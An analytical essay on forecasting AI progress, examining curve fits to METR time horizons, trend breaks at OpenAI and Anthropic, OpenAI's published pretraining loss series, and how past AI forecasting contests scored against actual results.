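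Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that the errors were not directly comparable, that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. In the abstract, they go further and argue that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

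Later models did not follow the S-curve. At its inflection in June 2025, the curve had to lie between the 50-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and the 2 hours 53 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection, so this curve's ceiling could not be much above six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

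That one result was not conclusive, because METR had switched to a newer set of tasks and the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. But by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Both curves had therefore forecast progress that was too slow, even the two-part model, which stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened.

### How long do trends last?

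In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a list of S-curve forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. The runners-up are official forecasts that solar installation was about to level off, and United Nations projections that the fall in birth rates would soon slow. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends. The airspeed record, for example, stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour after three or four generations of engine. But he argues that growth doesn't have to end when someone analyses it.

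Alexander picked these examples because the forecasters had predicted the bend too early, so they don't show how often such predictions are wrong. His more useful advice is to model whatever drives the trend, such as data centre construction and the rate of algorithmic progress. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has.

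Under the law, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a *b*/(*a* + *b*) chance of ending within the next *b* years. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so it has a 2/9 chance, or 22 percent, of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from 2017, which Alexander also mentions, lowers the 22 percent to 18 percent. If the trend started with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was about a year and a half old in early 2026 and had a 57 percent chance of ending within two years. The 2024 date fits Alexander's wording best, because that wording refers to the time since the trend last changed shape, and several measures of progress changed shape that year.

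The law also treats a speed-up and a slowdown alike. In March 2025, METR's seven-month doubling time had held for about six years, so the formula gave a 14 percent chance that it would change within a year, and it did. Events with a 14 percent chance happen fairly often, so this doesn't refute the law, but a forecaster who used the law to justify extending the old line would have predicted progress that was too slow.

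Lindy's law is therefore a fair reply to someone who expects a trend to bend now and gives no reason, but it is a poor way to predict when the trend will bend.

### Curves that reach infinity

People also make the opposite error and fit curves that steepen too much. On a logarithmic axis, faster-than-exponential growth bends upwards. The timelines model behind AI 2027 gave substantial weight to such a curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

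If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the second takes 4.95 months, the third 4.46, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 5.5/(1 − 0.9), or 55 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in a little over four and a half years.

One serious argument for a faster-than-exponential curve is that an AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. AI that speeds up AI research could also make it do so.

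Critics objected that the early date comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. The current level of ability has little effect on the date. The curve reaches a work month of 167 hours in about 30 months from a horizon of one hour, and in about 41 months from a horizon of one minute. Starting 60 times lower therefore delays the forecast by less than a year, compared with 32 months on an exponential that doubles every 5.5 months. The argument about infinite horizons also doesn't show when the steepening starts, or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

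Another objection was that the recent acceleration might be temporary, because developers were scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low base. One of the model's authors replied that their uncertainty about the current doubling time already covered this, and that their median of 5.5 months was longer than the recent trend implied. This answers the charge that they had simply extended the fastest stretch of the data, but it doesn't address the shape of the curve after that stretch.

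Forecasters outside the AI 2027 team also expected a temporary acceleration. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with the scale of pretraining, and that if the boost then ended, it would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November 2026, but the second forecast also covers 2027.

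Steady growth of tenfold a year is still exponential, but steeper. Under the 10 percent rule, a doubling time of four months in early 2026 would have fallen to about 3.2 months by November. The reported 3.6 months is halfway between those two figures, and estimates of doubling times are too rough to show whether the doubling time is shrinking as the rule predicts or staying constant.

### Eight curves on four measures

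In April 2026 Epoch AI tested how well different curves predict later results. It fitted each curve to the earliest AI models and measured its errors over the next six months. It then added one more data point, fitted the curve again, and repeated this until it had used all the data. The dispute over METR's S-curve did not include this kind of test, which is called expanding-window validation.

The study covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on the machine-learning test WeirdML. It compared eight curves. One was a straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. A third could break at a date chosen by the software. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

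Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best overall. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The data are consistent with either one change of slope in 2024 or a curve that keeps getting steeper.

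WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted it best. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who applies the faster slope to other kinds of work may expect progress too soon.

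Epoch AI checked whether its result depended on how it prepared the data. Developers now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also ran the analysis on daily values and on the main numbered releases alone. The broad conclusions did not change.

All five of the study's smooth alternatives to a straight line could only bend upwards, so it tested for acceleration and could not have found an S-curve. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight. For METR's data, the first round used models released up to January 2024, eight months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. No forecaster at that date would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. Including the break improves predictions once it has begun, but the study doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

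### A second break, at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines a more recent trend break. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models.

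METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This second range matters more to a forecaster because its lower end implies hardly any acceleration. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

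The qualification about well-specified tasks is easy to lose. Chan and Huamani (2026) began their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentioned well-specified tasks only later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but warns that it may not carry over to more complex work because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

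The estimate fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The shape of the break is uncertain too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in slope, but argues that the internal models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well.

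METR's recent trend was about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the break. The table shows three simplified histories that reach the same score after one year.

| What happened at the break | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years | Gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope became 1.9 times as steep | 28.5 | 57 | 85.5 |
| Jump of 4 points, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 28.5 | 53 | 77.5 |
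| Jump of 13.5 points, then the old slope | 28.5 | 43.5 | 58.5 |

Mistaking a one-time jump for a lasting change in slope makes a forecast too fast, and the opposite mistake makes it too slow. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* raised the possibility that Mythos had simply used more training compute than Anthropic's trend would suggest, which would make its lead temporary. METR, which saw Anthropic's compute data, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

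METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

The cause matters because an acceleration driven by AI could feed on itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling in the pace of progress would require. Capabilities depend on training compute and better methods. If compute did not accelerate, methods must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increased, the pace of improvement grows with the square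 root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as effective. Ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so Cotra estimates that labour is now perhaps ten times as effective.

If better models keep raising that figure, the new slope is only the first part of a steepening curve, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The calculation is sound given its assumptions, but one of them is that AI caused the doubling, and OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt that. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers had greatly increased their use of AI coding tools since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI assistance alone had doubled Anthropic's pace, we would expect a large effect at OpenAI too.

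### When the leader changes

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a simpler explanation of the two breaks by looking at each company separately. In this account, the slope of the leading ECI score roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI, which then dominated the frontier, began improving faster. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

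Each company sped up once, so the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as it used to. A reader who sees a doubling in 2024 and another in 2025 may think it is. In an invented example, Company A gains 8 points a year until year 2 and 16 a year afterwards, while Company B gains 10 a year until year 3 and 20 a year afterwards.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
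| 0 | 100 | 96 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 108 | 106 | 108 | 8 |
| 2 | 116 | 116 | 116 | 8 |
| 3 | 132 | 126 | 132 | 16 |
| 4 | 148 | 146 | 148 | 16 |
| 5 | 164 | 166 | 166 | 18 |
| 6 | 180 | 186 | 186 | 20 |

The best score accelerates twice, from 8 points a year to 16 and then to 20. A forecaster who multiplied the two companies' speed-ups would expect 32 points a year. A forecaster who saw only the best scores might fit a steepening curve and expect a third acceleration, although neither company is still speeding up.

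nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. Coding agents could not have caused the earlier break, because they were not good enough at the time. METR's 1.4-fold estimate for all developers fits this account, since a frontier that had already sped up should show a smaller second break than Anthropic does. It would also fit a real but modest effect of AI assistance, and METR based its view of the cause partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. The switch of leader is a good reason not to multiply the two breaks, but it doesn't establish what caused the second.

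A total can mislead in a similar way when its parts grow at different rates. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, even if neither company's growth was accelerating. Extrapolating the rise from 3.2 to 8 would predict growth above tenfold, which would require at least one company to grow faster than before.

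### Telling a real break from a chosen one

Anyone who searches a noisy series for the date where the slope changes most will usually find an apparent break. If a researcher tests ten dates, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a false break, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false break is 40 percent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only the date of an outside event, such as the release of a new kind of model, if they choose the event before looking at the chart.

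Leaving out models one at a time shows whether the break depends on a single release. Epoch AI used this method to see which curves stayed near the top of its rankings. Fitting a separate curve to each company's models reveals a change of leader. Allowing the trend to jump as well as change slope prevents one unusually large model from looking like a lasting acceleration. It also helps to repeat the analysis on tests that developers have not trained for, as WeirdML illustrates.

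The 2024 break does well on most of these checks. It appears on three measures and under several ways of preparing the data, and including it improved predictions of later models. Its main weaknesses are that it came largely from one company and from programming and mathematics. There is less evidence for Anthropic's break. It is visible in the ordinary ECI as well as in internal data, but estimates of its size range from almost nothing to nearly threefold, and there has been little time to test it on later models.

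Knowing the cause of a trend break would help us interpret it, but it is easy to come up with an explanation afterwards. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss happened because two years of stored-up research came out at once. That would make the break a catch-up rather than a lasting new pace.

Before the next models arrive, forecasters can also write down what each explanation predicts. For Anthropic, the predictions of a pure change of slope and a pure jump differ by 13.5 points after two years, almost a year of progress at the old rate, so results up to October 2027 should distinguish them. The gap between a 1.9-fold slope and a small jump with a 1.63-fold slope would be only about 4 points by then, which may be too small to detect.

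## Pretraining loss published by OpenAI and Anthropic

A break in the trend of test scores can come from any stage of training. Pretraining loss isolates the effect of pretraining, but developers rarely publish how it changes from one of their models to the next. For two years, outsiders argued about whether pretraining had stopped working without seeing this loss data, which would have been the most useful evidence.

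### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

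This evidence consisted of insiders' impressions of unreleased models and a plausible argument about data. Sutskever expected other methods to take over. Gary Marcus concluded more broadly that the reports confirmed language models had reached diminishing returns, and he forecast price wars, elusive profits and perhaps a burst financial bubble.

### Thirteen models and one private codebase

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained) that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each loss on the same text from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. Its researchers already relied on this test. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote staff who call the codebase their best held-out set, because they know it isn't public, and who joke that a model is its loss on that code.

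The table gives some of the values. The approximate losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column shows scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | – |
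| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

Pachocki also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should follow at about 0.68 to 0.70. On this code, GPT-4's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the 0.76 model's as a choice among 2.1. Over 100 tokens, this small per-token difference makes the newer model about three million times more likely to produce exactly the right code.

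METR fitted two straight line segments to the series, excluding an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 percent a year before the break (a factor of e^−0.022) and about 14 percent a year after it (e^−0.156).

A speed-up is surprising because the scaling formula predicts a slowdown. If compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by less each year.

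### How firm is the factor of seven?

Dividing the two slopes gives METR's headline ratio of 7.1. METR's alternative fits give ratios from about four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one is unstable mostly because the earlier slope is small. With the recent slope at 0.156, the ratio would drop to about 5 if the earlier slope were 0.032 instead of 0.022, and rise to 13 if it were 0.012. The earlier slope also depends heavily on GPT-3.5. A straight line through the losses of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 falls by about 0.030 a year, which gives a ratio of about 5. Without GPT-3.5, the line falls by 0.010 a year, because about 70 percent of the improvement between GPT-3.5 and the best of the other four had already happened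 by GPT-4. The ratio is then about 16.

The difference between METR's two slopes, 0.134 a year, is more stable, because the same changes to the earlier slope move it by less than a tenth. A forecaster should therefore say that loss began falling about 0.13 a year faster, and treat "seven times" as a rough description. But the recent slope is based on about nine months of releases from one company.

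A plot of released models also depends on which models a company chooses to sell, so a flat stretch may reflect that choice or a limit on what the company can train. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which OpenAI released two months later, and Mowshowitz judges GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, to be only about level with GPT-4.5. So for most of 2025, OpenAI could train a better base model than the ones it was releasing. It presumably preferred smaller models because they cost less to run and to train with reinforcement learning.

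### Could the measurement have caused the break?

Mowshowitz mentions that the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the series may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer splits code into 3 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 3 percent. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.877 in GPT-4's tokens, and the improvement in pretraining between the two models would be several times larger than the chart shows.

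An error like that would flatten the early part of the curve and exaggerate the ratio, but it couldn't produce the drop in 2026. To lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.78 without a better model, OpenAI would have had to switch to a tokenizer that splits the same code into 15 percent more tokens. The only switch Mowshowitz mentions came two years earlier.

Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A small set is unlikely to explain the break, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all their losses together. If the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of about 0.5 per token, the standard error of the average difference over only 10,000 independent tokens is 0.005. That is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,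 so their order is uncertain, but it is much smaller than the fall in 2026.

The kind of text is a bigger problem. Ivanov reports Ord's objection that recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. If the scaling formula's penalty for limited data works for code as it did for Hoffmann and colleagues' web text, training on four times as much code would cut that penalty by about a third without any new method or additional compute. Raschka also thinks some pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to include.

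Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They judged the models by benchmark scores instead of loss, because loss on a fixed text can't fairly compare models trained on different data. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better models and training methods. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, but changes in the training mix can clearly move a curve like OpenAI's.

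Ivanov tested Ord's objection on 19 open-weight models, measuring their losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice among them hardly changed how well loss predicted capability. This makes it less likely that the code test badly distorts comparisons between models. It doesn't rule out a distortion in OpenAI's own series, because none of the 19 models came from it and a strong correlation across models of very different sizes can exist despite a shift within one company's models.

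The dates are another weakness, because the chart places models by release or evaluation date, not by when OpenAI trained them, and the delay can vary. If the first model after the break came out nine months after its training and the last only three months after, then 15 months of training progress would appear in nine months of releases. Measured by training date, the slope would be 0.094 instead of 0.156, and the ratio would be about four. Shorter release delays could therefore explain a good part of the steepening, though hardly all of it. A forecaster who relied on the steeper slope would then expect the next models too soon.

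### Stored-up research or AI-driven research

gw argues that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that another five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, that leaves time for OpenAI to fix its problems and then scale up once or twice more.

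A rough calculation supports this. The effective compute needed to lower loss from 0.90 to 0.76 depends on the unknown loss floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a floor of 0.5 requires 16 times as much effective compute, and a floor of 0.6 about 60 times. Ord's figures imply that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year across the industry, or 144-fold in two years, so two years of stored-up progress would be enough in either case. A floor of 0.65 would require about 200 times as much, which the stored-up progress and the ordinary progress of 2026 could together provide. The exponents come from web text and older models, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

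AI-driven research would matter more for forecasts, because better models could keep steepening the curve. Pachocki expects something like this, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which would be after the break. The timing of the break also counts against AI as its main cause. Models released in February or March 2026 depended on research done largely in 2025. OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools has risen sharply since July, too late to affect those models, though it could have helped with later ones. METR does credit AI with most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but largely on redacted evidence.

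The two explanations lead to very different dates for a loss of 0.70, the upper end of Pachocki's next window.

| Assumed yearly fall in loss | Basis | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | METR's slope since February 2026 | under 5 months |
| 0.041 | Average from GPT-4 to November 2026 | about 1.5 years |
| 0.022 | METR's slope before the break | about 2.7 years |

If the break was a one-time catch-up, the average is the best guide, because it spreads the stored-up gains over the years in which researchers made them. A forecast that extends the steep segment would then be about a year too early. If AI now produces much of the progress, even the forecast in the first row could be too slow. The evidence favours a catch-up for the first part of the fall but gives little indication of how much AI contributed to the rest, so the models of 2027 will be a much better test than further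 analysis of these 13.

### Anthropic's series

A second company's data can help separate causes specific to OpenAI from industry-wide causes. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in response to Pachocki's article. According to Techkoll, METR then added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

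That difference fits gw's account, because a company that hadn't stalled had less to catch up on, so its curve should bend less. However, if Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, a stall at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Both companies may have gained from new hardware, better data or AI assistance at around the same time.

Each company measures its models on its own code, so the losses can't be compared. oaoage explains that only the slopes can be, but these also depend on the code. Suppose half of one company's code is boilerplate that every model predicts perfectly, and the other half is as hard as its rival's code. Its average loss will be half the rival's, and a given improvement will produce half the slope. But the boilerplate halves the slope both before and after a break, so the ratio between them stays the same. It is therefore better to compare the size of the bend in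 each company's series, measured by this ratio, than to compare the slopes directly, as long as the earlier slope isn't close to zero. OpenAI's earlier slope is nearly zero, which makes its bend look unusually large.

### More ability at the same loss

Kaplan objects to using loss as a measure of AI progress mainly because it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. The clearest example is o3, which scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI even though their losses differ by only 0.002. Most of that gain had already appeared in o1, which has the same loss as GPT-4o.

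GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a distinctly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, matching o3 through pretraining alone would have required a loss of about 0.84, which OpenAI did not reach until 2026. The comparison is rough because GPT-4.5's post-training also differed from GPT-4o's, but a forecaster who watched only loss would still have missed o3's 12-point lead over GPT-4.5.

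Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Loss can stay flat while a model learns to reason because loss measures how well the model predicts each next token of an existing text. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write out intermediate steps, check them and try again, which doesn't help it predict the next token of a program someone else wrote. Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in words before answering, doesn't lower its perplexity.

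In principle, the gap between a model's loss and its capability could be unlimited. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Real models are nothing like this, but Kaplan warns that a developer can change its loss by altering how it trains a model or formats the evaluation. If governments or companies set limits on loss, developers will have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, and forecasts based on loss will then predict progress that is too slow.

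Pretraining can still matter, partly because it may make later training more effective. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* points to open-source experiments in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pretraining compute. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that "these models" were scaled up because they weren't smart enough for training on human feedback to work. A lower loss may therefore both improve the base model and increase its gains from further training. In that case, the low-loss models of 2026 could gain more from the same reinforcement learning than GPT-4o did, and a forecaster who simply added the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning would predict too little progress.

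### Why capability scores didn't break with the loss

If loss tracks some part of intelligence, capability gains should have sped up when improvements in loss did. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own version, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a trend break at that time. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note. METR describes its research notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

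Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict a single one. On both indices, a model can write as much as it needs, so its score depends on both abilities. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in one ability during some periods and mainly in the other during the rest, and their overall scores could still have risen steadily.

For example, suppose lower loss added 2 points a year to the index before 2026 and 10 points a year afterwards, while better use of output tokens added 13 points a year before 2026 and 5 afterwards. The index would rise by 15 points a year throughout, even though the contribution from lower loss had grown fivefold.

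This explanation fits the history well. o1 and o3 gained many points with almost no change in loss, and the loss then fell quickly when pretraining improved again. But it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, and by a similar amount, and the note gives no separate evidence of that. Some trade-off is plausible, because researchers and compute devoted to one stage of training aren't available for the other.

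A simpler possibility is that the indices track a different company's models. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic has recently overtaken OpenAI at the frontier. A chart of the best score from any developer could therefore miss a speed-up at OpenAI. Charts of OpenAI's models alone would test this. METR's hypothesis could also be tested by making models answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's scores should then show a break in 2026 much like the one in its loss.

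Until someone runs these tests, forecasters shouldn't apply METR's factor of seven to capability. Loss fell much faster in 2026, but the indices kept rising at their earlier pace, so a forecast that capability will improve seven times as fast is probably far too high.

### Was there a wall?

OpenAI's figures partly confirm the 2024 reports, since its pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pretraining had very nearly plateaued for the models OpenAI was releasing in 2025, although Raschka argued that year that it was not plateauing. A fall in loss in 2026 shows only that the plateau was temporary.

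But Orion, the disappointing model behind the reports, was not evidence that scaling had failed. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5, and its loss was 3.7 percent lower than GPT-4's. In *GPT 4.5*, a member of OpenAI's staff says the company treats each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increment, which makes half a number about tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that a tenfold increase from GPT-4's compute lowers total loss by only about 2 percent. The formula describes different text, so the two percentages needn't match, but GPT-4.5 did not fall short of the prediction. People who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 wanted more than a tenfold increase in compute could provide.

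The larger error was to infer that capability would stall. The ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. Progress on most of Epoch AI's measures sped up with the reasoning models of 2024. OpenAI had previewed the first of these, o1, two months before the reports appeared, so the evidence against a general stall was already public. Forecasters who treated the trouble with pretraining as a limit on AI as a whole greatly underestimated progress.

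## Scored forecasts: who was wrong, and in which direction

A prediction that AI progress will stall is hard to score unless it comes with a number and a date. Some forecasters have given both for benchmark scores, revenue or time horizons, and a few have also published their reasons. Their records show how large the errors were and sometimes whether a misread plot caused them.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

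In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years.

In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round of a forecasting contest. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9 percent when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent, a level they had not expected until 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 68. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system.

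A single system, Google's Minerva, caused the MATH miss. Google released it on the day the forecasts came due, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that it raised the record from 7 percent to 50 percent. If the deadline had fallen a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Forecasters had very little to extrapolate from. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post recalled that the only published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without the step-by-step reasoning that later systems used. Both models scored too low to show when scores would rise. The forecasts were therefore wrong mainly because of a new combination of methods, but forecasters also gave too narrow a range.

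Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but that explains only part of the problem. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and that forecast had no such limit. Minerva's score was at around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

In July 2022 Steinhardt made personal forecasts of the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. In the published reasoning, Steinhardt misread scaling slightly by estimating the gain from a larger model while holding the training data fixed, although developers usually train larger models on more text. This lowered the MATH forecast by about two points, but other errors more than offset it, leaving the median slightly too high.

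Hypermind's forecasters made a different mistake on MMLU that summer. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2 percent. GPT-4 then scored 86.4 percent. The forecasters could have set their median below what developers could already achieve without misreading a curve.

### Experts and superforecasters

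The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and climate or superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events of many kinds. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

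| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists did worse on climate technology because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and progress was slow. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The AI experts' advantage may therefore come as much from a general expectation of rapid change as from a better understanding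 of AI.

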